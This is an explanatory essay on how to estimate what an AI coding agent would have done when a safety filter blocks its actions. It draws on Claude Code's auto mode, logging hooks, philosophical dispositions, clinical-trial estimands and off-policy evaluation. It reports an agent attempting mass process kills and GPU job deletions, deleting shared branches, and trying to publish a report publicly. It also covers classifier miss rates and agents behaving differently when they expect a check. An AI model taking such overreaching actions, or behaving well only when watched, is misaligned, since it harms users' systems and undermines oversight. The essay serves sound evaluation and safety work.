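# Evaluating what an agent would have done when a safety filter blocks its actions

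## What does a safety filter hide, and what stays in the log?

A safety filter checks the actions an AI agent proposes, such as a computer command or a turn of a steering wheel, before they are carried out. It allows each action, blocks it, or replaces it with a safer one. Such filters are common in robotics and control engineering, and everyday software now uses them too. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has run behind one by default on its main subscription plans since August 2026. A filter that works well makes the agent harder to assess, because the actions an assessor would most like to study never run. Developers still need some idea of what the agent would do unfiltered, because filters miss some unsafe actions, users switch them off, and the same model may end up in a product that has none.

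Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such action from inside the company. During a long session, Claude, the model behind Claude Code, tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode, the safety filter, flagged the commands before they ran.

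Afterwards, we know the text of the commands, if somebody kept it, that the filter stopped them, and some of what Claude did next. Anthropic reports that in this case and two others on the same list, Claude either found a safer route by itself or checked with the user. We can only infer what the commands would have done from their wording. That inference is probably sound, since the intended effect of a mass kill across two thousand pods is fairly clear. But nobody saw whether Claude's account had the permissions to carry it out, whether the training jobs could have restarted from a saved copy, or whether Claude would have noticed the first failures and stopped before the queued deletions ran.

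### Proposed and executed actions

An agent here means an AI system that acts in steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. This rule is usually probabilistic, so the same agent given the same request may ask a question one time and delete a directory the next. The proposed action is the one the agent tries to take, and the executed action is the one that runs after the filter has decided.

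*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a paper on filters for machines that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, puts the relation between the two in one formula:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} \hat{u}_t & \text{if } r(y_t, \hat{u}_t) = 0 \\ \pi_b(y_t) & \text{if } r(y_t, \hat{u}_t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

At step $t$ the agent observes $y_t$ and proposes $\hat{u}_t$. The filter $r$ returns 0 to accept or 1 to refuse. If it accepts, the executed action $u_t$ is the proposal. If it refuses, a backup controller $\pi_b$ chooses a different action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same setup as a monitor that evaluates each command and an intervention mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. A coding agent usually has no backup controller. The refused command does not run, and an error message replaces its output.

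The formula has two letters for the action, $\hat{u}$ and $u$, and a good deal depends on which of them somebody wrote down.

### One tool call through auto mode

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read or edit a file, run a command or fetch a web page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a project's code). Claude lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern to match the old ones and issues a command to delete them.

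According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first checks any standing rules the user has set, which can allow a kind of command, forbid it, or require the user's approval. It then lets through read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that judges the action. So Claude can read the project's files without review, while the branch deletion goes to the classifier.

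As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast check that answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it clears the call, the call runs. If it flags the call, a slower check reviews the same material and reasons before deciding, which filters out false alarms. Both stages use only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's commentary so that the agent could not persuade the classifier, and the output of earlier tools because it can contain hostile instructions. In the branches example, the classifier blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

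The agent receives the denial in place of the command's output, with an instruction to look for a safer path and respect the block. In the current version, the reason given is usually just the name of the rule that matched, such as data exfiltration. Claude then tries again, and may ask which branches to remove, propose deleting only the local copies, or propose something close to the original command. Each new proposal goes through the same checks. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks a person to approve actions. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials to zero, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026 version), but the count towards twenty continues throughout the session.

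The rule for unattended runs changed during 2026. In March, Anthropic wrote that such a run would end at the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action fails and Claude keeps working. An evaluator who counted denials per unattended session across 2026 would be comparing records that stop at the limit with records that continue past it.

The pattern extends beyond one company. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built guardrails that pass a proposed tool call, block it, or return it with corrective feedback. The agent revises and retries up to a set number of times, after which a person gets an alert with the full interaction history.

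Operators can attach small programs (hooks) to events in a Claude Code session. Anthropic's hooks reference lists an event for auto-mode denials, which delivers the blocked call's exact input and the reason for the denial. A separate event delivers the input and the tool's response, but only for calls that ran successfully. The log of the branch deletion can therefore contain the input and the reason, but no response.

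The denial event does not fire when a fixed rule forbids a call, when another hook blocks it, or when a person rejects it at a prompt. It does fire when Claude Code blocks a call only because the classifier returned no usable verdict, but Anthropic leaves those denials out of the list of recent denials in Claude Code's menu. Two counts of blocked actions from the same session can therefore differ, and neither is a count of dangerous actions. A hook that runs before each tool call gives a fuller list of the calls the agent proposed, but it misses calls with malformed input, which fail before it runs.

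### Four things that can go missing

If the log holds only executed actions, it omits blocked proposals, and the mass kill would leave no trace. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring an agent to write each intention to a durable shared log before anything runs. Separate components add votes on whether the intention is safe, and another writes a commit or an abort. Only a commit leads to execution and a result entry, but an aborted action still leaves the intention, the votes and the abort in the log. That record is enough for some evaluations. *HazardAuditor* (2026), for example, judges whether a computer-use agent's session was unsafe by what the agent attempted. An agent counts as safe if it comes across a planted instruction to send off credentials and declines, but unsafe if it calls the network tool with the credential, even if the call fails.

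A blocked action has no effect for the log to record, so the log cannot show whether the action would have been harmful. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches the cluster, picks the job with the closest name and tries to delete it. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the job might belong to someone else, but it might also have been the right job.

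The filter also hides what would have happened from the blocked step to the end of the task. This gap is easy to overlook because the log does contain later steps, but the agent took them after receiving a refusal. In one incident on Anthropic's list, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report to a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied that and asked the user what to do, so the rest of the session reflects the user's answer. Had the report been published, Claude might have announced success and finished, shared the link, or realised the mistake and taken the page down, and the harm differs in each case.

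The hardest thing to see is how the agent would behave over many sessions if it had never encountered the filter. A denial may make an agent more careful or more inventive for the rest of a session, and developers may have trained it with a filter in place. Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the same model in another mode is a slightly different agent even before the filter blocks anything.

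A blocked command does not show why the agent issued it. Anthropic lists four possible causes: overeagerness, an honest mistake about how far a command reaches, hostile instructions planted in something the agent read, and a model with goals of its own, which the company says it does not currently see in practice. The block looks the same in every case, but what the agent would have done next without it probably depends on the cause. An agent that misjudged a command's reach has reason to stop when it sees the damage, while an agent following planted instructions does not.

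### What each arrangement leaves behind

Auto mode blocks the action and logs it. A filter can also silently replace the action or hand the decision to a person. Some systems may have no filter, only a reviewer who reads the record later.

| Arrangement | The proposal | Its effect | Rest of the episode | Tendencies without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block and log | Kept | Never happens | Seen only as it went after a denial | Hidden |
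| Silent replacement | Lost unless logged separately | Never happens; the log has the replacement's effect | Seen only as it went after the replacement | Hidden |
| Approval prompt | Kept | Seen for approved actions | Seen as it went after a yes or a no | Hidden |
| Review after the fact | Kept if logged before the action ran | Seen | Seen | Seen, for the tasks on record |

Silent replacement is the usual arrangement in robotics, and it loses the most. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a filter as a function $\phi$ that takes a situation $s$ and a proposed action $a$ and returns the action $\phi(s,a)$ that runs. A perfect filter leaves every safe action as it is and turns any other into a safe one. If the agent's policy is $\pi$, the policy an observer sees in operation is

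$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(B \mid s) = \pi(\{a : \phi(s,a) \in B\} \mid s).$$

The probability that the filtered system executes an action in some set $B$ is the probability that the agent proposes an action that the filter maps to an action in $B$. The filter can map several proposals to the same executed action, so the executed action alone doesn't reveal which one the agent proposed. For example, when a car approaches a busy junction, the filter might turn "accelerate" into "brake". An agent that proposes braking 99 times in 100 and an agent that proposes it once in 100 would then both brake every time.

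Keeping the proposals helps only if the log also marks which of them the filter changed. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the consequences of proposing $a$ are by definition the consequences of executing $\phi(s,a)$. This is sensible for training, but it produces log entries in which the agent proposed to accelerate into the junction and the car slowed down with nobody hurt. An analyst who did not know about the filter would conclude that accelerating there is harmless. Raw override counts can also mislead, since an agent unaware of the filter may repeat one unsafe proposal step after step and trigger an override each time.

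According to Anthropic, a Claude Code hook can rewrite a command's input before it runs, and the event that follows execution contains the arguments sent to the tool. A log built only from that event could attribute a command to the agent that the agent never wrote.

Approval prompts, like classifiers, leave the agent's proposed action in the log. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and Anthropic's telemetry records whether the answer was accept or reject and whether it came from a setting, a hook or the user. The difference is that every approved call has an effect, so the log also contains real outcomes, though only for calls that looked acceptable to somebody. People who face many prompts stop reading them closely, and a user who approves everything by habit leaves a far more informative record of the agent,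 because it includes the outcomes of calls that an attentive user would have rejected.

Reviewing an agent's actions after they run hides none of their effects, but it doesn't prevent any harm. Before auto mode existed, Anthropic's incident log already included a case in which Claude deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, which looks like the source of the branch example above. When a deletion has run, investigators can count the missing branches, see whether the agent noticed, and read what it did next. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, objects that systems of this kind record only realised effects. Their records cannot be used to determine whether a different set of rules should have allowed an action, because nobody captured the exact action and the circumstances of the decision before it ran. The objection is fair, and better record-keeping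 would fix that problem, but it would not supply the effect of an action that a filter stopped.

### Zero executed harm

Suppose a company runs an agent behind a filter for a year and no dangerous action executes. The share of steps in which a dangerous action runs is a product:

$$\text{executed danger} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{miss rate}$$

The attempt rate is the share of steps in which the agent proposes a dangerous action, and the miss rate is the share of those proposals that the filter lets through. Multiplying the two gives the share of steps in which a dangerous action gets past the filter. If the filter stops every dangerous action the agent proposes, the miss rate is zero and so is the product, whatever the attempt rate. An agent that proposes a disastrous action once in a million steps and an agent that proposes one every ten steps would then both have a record of no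 dangerous actions carried out.

Real filters miss some actions, and Anthropic publishes figures for auto mode. The little harm that gets through is a biased sample of the agent's conduct because it comes only from actions the filter fails to recognise. It therefore reflects the filter's weak spots at least as much as the agent's habits. An agent whose dangerous proposals were all as blatant as the mass kill would add nothing to this sample. A year without an incident is good news for the company's cluster, but the company would also see no incidents if the agent had tried to delete the cluster every afternoon and the filter had blocked every attempt.

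## What does "what the agent would have done" mean?

Someone who asks what a filtered agent would have done without the filter could mean at least five things. Each is a different estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity someone sets out to estimate. They differ in what the evaluator imagines changing: nothing, one of the filter's decisions, the whole filter, what the agent expects, or how its developers trained it.

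### Five estimands

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe an agent built on a language model with two equations. With the filter $\phi$ added, they become

$$A_t = f_A(S_t, U^A_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, \phi(S_t, A_t), U^S_t).$$

The proposed action $A_t$ depends on the current state $S_t$ and on chance, $U^A_t$. The next state depends on the action that runs, $\phi(S_t, A_t)$, and also on chance. The state includes the model's input text and its parameters, the numbers learned in training. Here it must also include the files and servers the agent acts on.

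A potential outcome is the value a quantity would take under a stated condition, whether or not that condition ever held. Let $Y(f, b, \theta)$ be the harm done in a session, and let $D(f, b, \theta)$ equal 1 if the agent proposes at least one dangerous action in the session and 0 otherwise. The filter setting $f$ is on, off, or off at step $k$ only. The agent's expectation $b$ is 1 if it has reason to think something may block its actions, and 0 if it believes nothing will. The agent's parameters $\theta$ are $\theta_F$ if it was trained with a filter in place and $\theta_0$ if it was trained without one.

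The attempt rate with the filter in place involves no imagined change:

$$\Pr[D(\text{on}, 1, \theta_F) = 1].$$

This version counts sessions, so retries after a refusal do not inflate it.

The harm of a single miss is the extra harm if the filter had let through one action that it blocked, at step $k$, and had worked normally afterwards:

$$E[Y(\text{off}_k, 1, \theta_F) - Y(\text{on}, 1, \theta_F) \mid \text{block at } k].$$

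Silent absence means that the filter is missing for the whole episode and the agent doesn't know it is missing. The estimand is $E[Y(\text{off}, 1, \theta_F)]$. The agent starts with the same expectations as in deployment, though it may revise them when a command it thought risky goes through.

If the agent believes nothing will be blocked, $b$ changes as well. The evaluator then wants $\Pr[D(\text{off}, 0, \theta_F) = 1]$ for its behaviour and $E[Y(\text{off}, 0, \theta_F)]$ for the harm.

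An agent trained without a filter has different parameters, and the harm it would do is $E[Y(\text{off}, 0, \theta_0)]$. If the developers never trained the deployed model behind a filter, this equals the previous quantity.

### One deletion, five answers

Consider again the request to "clean up old branches", with invented numbers. The project has three repositories, each with four old-looking branches whose work exists nowhere else. In 1,000 sessions with the filter on, the agent tries 300 times to delete the first repository's shared branches. The filter blocks each attempt, the agent asks the user, and the user says to delete only the local copies.

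| Estimand | What the agent does | Sessions with an attempt | Branches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate, filter on | Tries, is refused, asks the user | 300 | 0 |
| Harm of a single miss | Deletes in the first repository, is refused at the second, asks the user | 300 | 1,200 |
| Silent absence | Deletes in all three and never asks | 300 | 3,600 |
| Belief that nothing will be blocked | Asks first more often, otherwise deletes in all three | 150 | 1,800 |
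| Training without a filter | Rarely asks, deletes in all three | 500 | 6,000 |

The agent's question to the user makes the logged session look responsible, but the agent asked it because the filter refused its action. Had the filter been silently absent, nothing would have prompted the agent to ask. The number of sessions with an attempt would still be 300, because the filter does not change the agent's situation until it blocks something. For the same reason, a session with no blocks would have gone the same way with the filter silently absent.

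The last two rows could have shown the opposite effects. This agent treats the filter as a safety net and is more careful without it. An agent that held back because it expected a refusal would become bolder without the filter. Whether training behind a filter makes an agent more or less careful is also unknown until someone measures it.

The table gives totals over many sessions. It is harder to determine what would have happened in one particular session, because the agent's choices depend partly on chance. Pona and colleagues infer the chance factors from what the agent did and carry them over to the imagined case. They argue for carrying over an action's meaning rather than its exact wording. In their example, an agent in a text game picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. If option 2 means facing a lion in the next scene, the sensible prediction is that the agent will be cautious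 again, whereas a method based on wording would predict option 2 again. For the branch deletion, an evaluator would have to decide whether to carry over this particular command or a general carelessness with other people's work.

### Masks and finks

Philosophers have long argued about how a thing's dispositions relate to what it would do. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among those who endorsed this view. An evaluator who sees no destruction in the log and concludes that the agent is not destructive relies on something similar.

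Johnston, in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), describes a glass cup with packing inside it. When a cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many bonds break. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup would survive a blow, but it is still fragile. Johnston says the packing masks the cup's fragility.

C. B. Martin's counterexample, published in 1994, is a device called an electro-fink. In one version, an electro-fink attached to a live wire makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live until it is touched, but it would not conduct if touched. Lewis observes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit-breaker would do this. A fink removes the disposition when the trigger comes, while a mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect.

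A safety filter works as a mask. The agent forms and sends the command, and the filter, which is outside the agent, stops it before any branch is deleted. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, notes that a glass in bubble wrap is fragile, although the glass and wrap together are not. Similarly, the logs record what the agent and filter do together. Turyn also counts wrapping that only makes breakage less likely as a mask, so a filter that sometimes fails can still be one. In its March 2026 tests, Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions that Claude had attempted out of overeagerness.

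The comparison between a blocked agent and a packed glass holds for the blocked action but is weaker for what the agent does next. A glass that survives a blow inside its packing is much the same afterwards, but an agent chooses its next step after seeing the refusal.

An agent that behaves well because it knows of the filter is closer to a fink. When it might delete something, it also expects a check, and that expectation removes the inclination. The timing differs from Martin's wire, though, because an agent that learns of the filter at the start of a session has changed before any temptation arises. Johnston's shy chameleon is a nearer match, since it is green in the dark and turns red when somebody is about to look at it. He also gives a real example, rhodopsin, a pigment in the eye that is crimson until light bleaches it. People can see the crimson only in light too weak to bleach it.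 An evaluator of a filter-aware agent similarly needs a way to observe the agent without changing it, and an agent that recognises a test may change for that reason too.

The agent also may not lose its disposition when it reads that a filter is active. Martin's wire goes dead, but the model's parameters don't change, so the agent may keep a stable tendency to delete whenever it expects no one to stop it. Lewis ties dispositions to a thing's intrinsic properties. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother, and Lewis assigns the dangerous disposition to the brother. By the same reasoning, we should credit the filter with safety if the model does no harm only because the filter is there, and credit the model if its restraint would last after the filter was removed.

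According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen dispute these counterexamples. They reply that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Turyn objects that there are endless possible masks, so no description could exclude them all. This is a serious problem for a definition of fragility, but it matters less to an evaluator, who can write the circumstances into the description, as Choi and Gundersen do, and needs to cover only those that differ between the logs and the decision at hand.

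### Rescue medication

Clinical trials have the same problem when a patient does badly on the assigned treatment and doctors add another drug, known as rescue medication. Bretz (2025) gives the example of a patient who would score 7 on the active treatment. On placebo, the same patient would stop taking it because it was not working, take rescue medication and score 6. The difference of 1 compares the treatment with placebo plus rescue medication. If the patient would have scored 2 on placebo alone, the treatment's own effect is 5.

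Regulators in the United States and Europe have adopted an international guideline on such cases, ICH E9(R1). The American edition, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), uses the term "intercurrent event" for anything after treatment begins that affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. A block by a safety filter fits this definition well. Trial designers have to say how they will handle intercurrent events when they define the estimand, before they choose a method of analysis.

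The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), describes several strategies. The treatment-policy strategy uses the patient's outcome whether or not the patient took rescue medication, which in effect makes the rescue part of the treatment. The equivalent for an agent is the harm recorded with the filter on, whether or not the filter refused any actions. A hypothetical strategy estimates what the outcome would have been in a scenario without the event, and silent absence is an estimand of this kind. A composite strategy counts the event itself as a bad outcome, just as the attempt rate counts a dangerous proposal against the agent even when the filter stops it.

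The European Medicines Agency warns against wording hypotheticals loosely. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none was available or that the patient did not need any. "If nothing had been blocked" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the session had no filter or that the agent proposed nothing dangerous. The second reading would make any agent look safe.

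Some hypotheticals are also more useful than others. The agency accepts that it may be important to ask what would have happened if patients had no access to rescue medication. It is doubtful about asking how patients who stopped because of an adverse reaction would have done had they continued, since someone would first have to explain how that was possible. Asking how an agent would have turned out if trained without a filter similarly requires an explanation of what would have replaced the filter's refusals. Developers might have used human corrections, simulated damage or nothing at all, and each choice could produce a different agent.

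Statisticians still disagree about how widely to use hypothetical estimands. Fleming (2025) regrets that the guideline has led many trials to propose hypothetical and related strategies for their main results. The guideline accepts that such estimands may need assumptions that are hard to justify. When the more relevant estimand can't be estimated reliably, it suggests that a treatment-policy result may still support a decision, and it recommends reporting both with their limitations. It also suggests reporting a treatment-policy result together with the share of patients who took additional medication. Similarly, a company that reports zero harm with a safety filter in place could also report how many actions the filter blocked.

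### Matching the estimand to the decision

A company considering removing the filter needs more than the attempt rate, because the damage depends on what happens after the first action succeeds. It needs the silent-absence estimand if the agent will not know about the change, and the one with the changed belief if it will. The company also has to say what would replace the filter. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about public bodies that use predictive models. Without the model, a court or a housing office would fall back on staff judgement or manual rules, so the model should be compared with those.

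For Claude Code, the fallback might be a person who approves each action, or no check at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which it had swapped one prompt for a dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If people like these reviewed the 300 branch deletions, they would stop about 41 and let 259 run. Human approval may therefore be much closer to no filter than it sounds, although the testers were not working on their own projects and real users might be more careful.

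A company that keeps the filter needs the attempt rate, the miss rate and the harm of a single miss to judge how far to trust it. With a miss rate of 10%, the agent in the example would get 30 of its 300 deletions through, and 120 branches would be lost per 1,000 sessions. That estimate may be optimistic, because it assumes the filter blocks the next command after a miss. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. The same apparent consent would probably cover the second and third repositories too, so all three deletions would run in those 30 sessions and 360 branches would be lost.

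To judge the model itself, evaluators need the estimand in which the agent believes nothing will be blocked, because another product may use the same model without a filter and tell it so. The estimand in which the agent was trained without a filter matters mainly to developers who want to know whether their training method made the model safer. The attempt rate behind the filter is not a reliable substitute for either, even though it is already in the logs. In the example, it would make the model look twice as likely to attempt a deletion as it is when it expects no filter (300 sessions against 150). For an agent that attempts fewer deletions when it expects a filter, it would give too low a figure, and evaluators could not tell from the attempt rate alone which kind of agent they had.

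## Why can the logs not simply be reweighted?

Statisticians often have to judge one policy using data gathered under another, which is called off-policy evaluation. For example, a hospital may want to assess a new treatment rule using old patient records. Here the logging policy, which produced the data, is the agent with the filter, and the target policy, which we want to evaluate, is the agent without it. The standard method reweights the log entries so that they resemble what the target policy would have produced, but it depends on a condition that a safety filter breaks.

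### How the weights work

Suppose an old version of a coding agent has handled 1,000 requests to tidy up a project. In 100 of them it deleted files without asking, and 20 of those deletions did damage. In the other 900 it asked the user first and did no damage. Its developers want to estimate how often a new version would do damage if it deletes without asking half the time. The log contains a fifth as many of these deletions as the new version would make, so they count each one five times. That gives 100 damaging deletions per 1,000 requests, or 10%. This estimate is right as long as a deletion is equally risky whichever version makes it.

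In general, let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the logging policy executes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that the target policy would. If entry $i$ in the log records harm $y_i$, the inverse-propensity estimate of the target policy's harm is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\, y_i.$$

Most popular methods of off-policy evaluation build on this estimator, according to Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. To see why it works, let $h(s,a)$ be the average harm from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The action turns up in the log with probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, and when it does, it contributes $h(s,a)$ times its weight. Summing over actions gives

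$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\,h(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,h(s,a).$$

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the harm that the target policy would cause. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. This assumes that the log includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. It also assumes overlap, which means that $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ must be above zero wherever $\pi(a \mid s)$ is, because otherwise there is no logging probability to cancel.

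### Propensity zero

Consider a filter that blocks actions without substituting others. The agent proposes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the filter lets it run with probability $p(s,a)$, its propensity. The action runs with probability $\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s,a)$, so its weight is

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s,a)} = \frac{1}{p(s,a)}.$$

The agent's own probabilities cancel out of the weight, so nobody has to know them. But if the filter always makes the same decision about the same action, $p$, the probability that it allows the action, is either 1 or 0. Every action that ran gets a weight of 1, so reweighting leaves the log unchanged. A blocked action would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and it has no recorded outcome to weight.

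*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes random from deterministic failures of overlap. In a random failure, a possible combination happens to be missing from the data, and a larger sample might contain it. In a deterministic failure, the combination cannot occur, such as a hysterectomy in a biological male. A filter with fixed rules causes a deterministic failure. The blocked action could still have run without the filter, so it makes sense to ask what it would have done. The problem also occurs outside AI agents. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, says overlap often fails in real systems because they enforce hard eligibility rules or safety constraints.

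A made-up example, reused in later sections, shows how large the error is. An agent makes 100,000 proposals, and the filter blocks 1,000 of them.

| | Proposals | Harmful if run | Harm in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran | 99,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Blocked | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 300 | 100 |

For now, we count each proposal separately and ignore what would have come after it. The true rate of harm without the filter is 300 in 100,000, or 0.3%. The inverse-propensity estimate is 0.1%, because all the weights are 1 and the blocked proposals contribute nothing.

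Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula for this error. If $\mathcal{U}(s)$ is the set of actions that the logging policy never executes in situation $s$, then

$$\text{bias} = -\,E_s\!\left[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{U}(s)} \pi(a \mid s)\,h(s,a)\right].$$

The estimate is too low by exactly the harm that the target policy would do through the missing actions. In the example, 1% of proposals are missing and 20% of those are harmful, so the estimate is 0.2 percentage points too low.

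Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the true value. With 100,000 proposals, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. With ten million in the same proportions, it runs from 0.098% to 0.102%, which would make an evaluator more confident in an estimate that is a third of the true value.

The bias can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent makes 100,000 proposals behind the same filter. The filter blocks 10,000, of which 5,000 would have been harmful, and 50 of the 90,000 that run do harm. The estimate for this agent is 0.05%, half the first agent's, but its true rate is 5.05%. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that a system that chooses a policy by this method can similarly pick a much worse one, even with unlimited data.

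The method in effect gives every missing action an outcome of zero. In an online shop, where zero means no sale, that is a cautious guess. When the outcome is harm, zero is the best possible result, so the evaluator has assumed that everything the filter blocked was safe. Scoring harmful actions as 1 and harmless ones as 0 gives a harm rate of 0.1%. If the evaluator instead scored harmless actions as 1 and harmful ones as 0, the same log would give 98.9% harmless, or 1.1% harm. These are the lowest and highest harm rates that the log allows. When Sachdeva and colleagues moved their rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, the plain weighting method did far worse, even though the task was the same.

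The weights can at least be used to measure how much is missing. Sachdeva and colleagues show that, on average, the mean weight and the target policy's share of missing actions add up to 1. Here the mean weight is 0.99, so 1% of the agent's actions are missing. An evaluator who has the blocked proposals can count them instead.

A filter built on an AI classifier may give different verdicts on the same command. If it let each flagged action through with probability 1 in 1,000, overlap would technically hold, and about one of the 1,000 flagged actions would run. That action would have a weight of 1,000, so the estimate would rise by a percentage point if the action did harm and not at all if it didn't. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) notes that such weak overlap makes weighted estimates more variable and worsens the errors of methods that rely on a fitted model.

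### Fitting a model to the actions that ran

An evaluator could instead fill in the blocked cases with a regression model trained on the executed actions to predict harm from the situation and the action, but its predictions could be far too low. Only about one in 1,000 executed actions was harmful, so a model that didn't distinguish the blocked actions from the executed ones would predict about one harmful action among those blocked, rather than 200.

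A better model might find that harm rises with the number of files a command deletes, and extend that trend to the blocked commands. The extended trend can't be checked against the log, because the filter blocks commands at about the point where they begin to look dangerous. If the largest deletion that ever ran affected ten files, the model's prediction for ten thousand depends on the type of curve somebody chose to fit.

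In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on intensive-care records to recommend treatment for sepsis. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on very sick patients who went untreated, so it rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had a poor record.

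Extrapolation can also work. In experiments on image labels and credit-card data, Sachdeva and colleagues ruled out any action to which the logging policy gave a probability below 1%, and regression models filled the gaps quite well. But performance dropped substantially when the models had fewer input features. The image task was also easier than the filter problem in one respect, because a label ruled out for one picture could still appear for others. If a filter blocks mass deletions everywhere, the model has no examples of them to learn from. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats actions missing from every context as a harder problem than ordinary limited overlap.

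"Doubly robust" estimators start from a model's predictions and correct them using the model's weighted errors on the actions that ran. Those errors can't be measured for blocked actions, so the predictions for them go uncorrected. In the example, if the model predicted 0.1% harm for the blocked proposals and the truth was 20%, the overall estimate would be 0.199 percentage points too low, hardly better than with no model.

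Tamano suggests using earlier situations to get round this. Suppose the filter allows a deletion in a test copy of a system and blocks it in the live one. An hour earlier, the session could still have led to either, so the deletion had some chance of running. DOLCE bases its weights on this earlier probability. The method requires the model's error to be the same in the test copy and the live system, given the earlier situation and the action. That is hard to believe here, since the filter separates the two cases because a deletion is likely to have different effects in them. We can't check it from the log either, because the log has no outcomes from the live system.

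### Episodes of many steps

Harm usually depends on the whole sequence of actions in an agent's episode. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. If the filter never intervened, every step has weight 1. At a blocked step, the log contains a refusal in place of the agent's command. That refusal could not have happened without the filter, so the step has weight 0 and the whole episode contributes nothing to the estimate.

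If the filter blocks each step independently with probability 1%, it leaves $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of 100-step episodes untouched, and about 13% of 200-step episodes. A filter that blocks one action in a hundred can therefore make most episodes unusable. In practice, blocks tend to cluster, because an agent may retry after a refusal, and this leaves more episodes untouched. If the 100,000 proposals in the example came from 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, independent blocks would leave about 366 episodes untouched. If each affected episode had ten blocks, 900 would be untouched.

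An evaluator can recover some of the rest by using each episode up to its first block. If blocks are independent, this keeps on average the first 63 steps of a 100-step episode, or the first 86 of a 200-step episode. The shortened episodes still omit any harm that the blocked action would have started.

The untouched episodes are also a biased sample, because in them the agent never tried anything that the filter would block. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar problem in their sepsis data. Of 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments that the algorithm would have chosen. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. One estimator ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because the only patients who counted towards that policy's estimate were those who had needed no treatment.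 The review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* recommends larger datasets but warns that the extra patients may not have received the treatments of interest either.

So far the weights have been 0 or 1, because the agent is the same with and without the filter. If the agent would also act differently, for example because it believes that nothing will be blocked, the weight at each step also depends on how the agent's action probabilities change. Small differences multiply over a long episode, and the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps (Liu, Tang et al., 2018, *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*). *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2026) measured the weights for language-model agents on four benchmarks and found that they spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Using the weights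 to rank agents of varying quality tended to reverse the true order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61.

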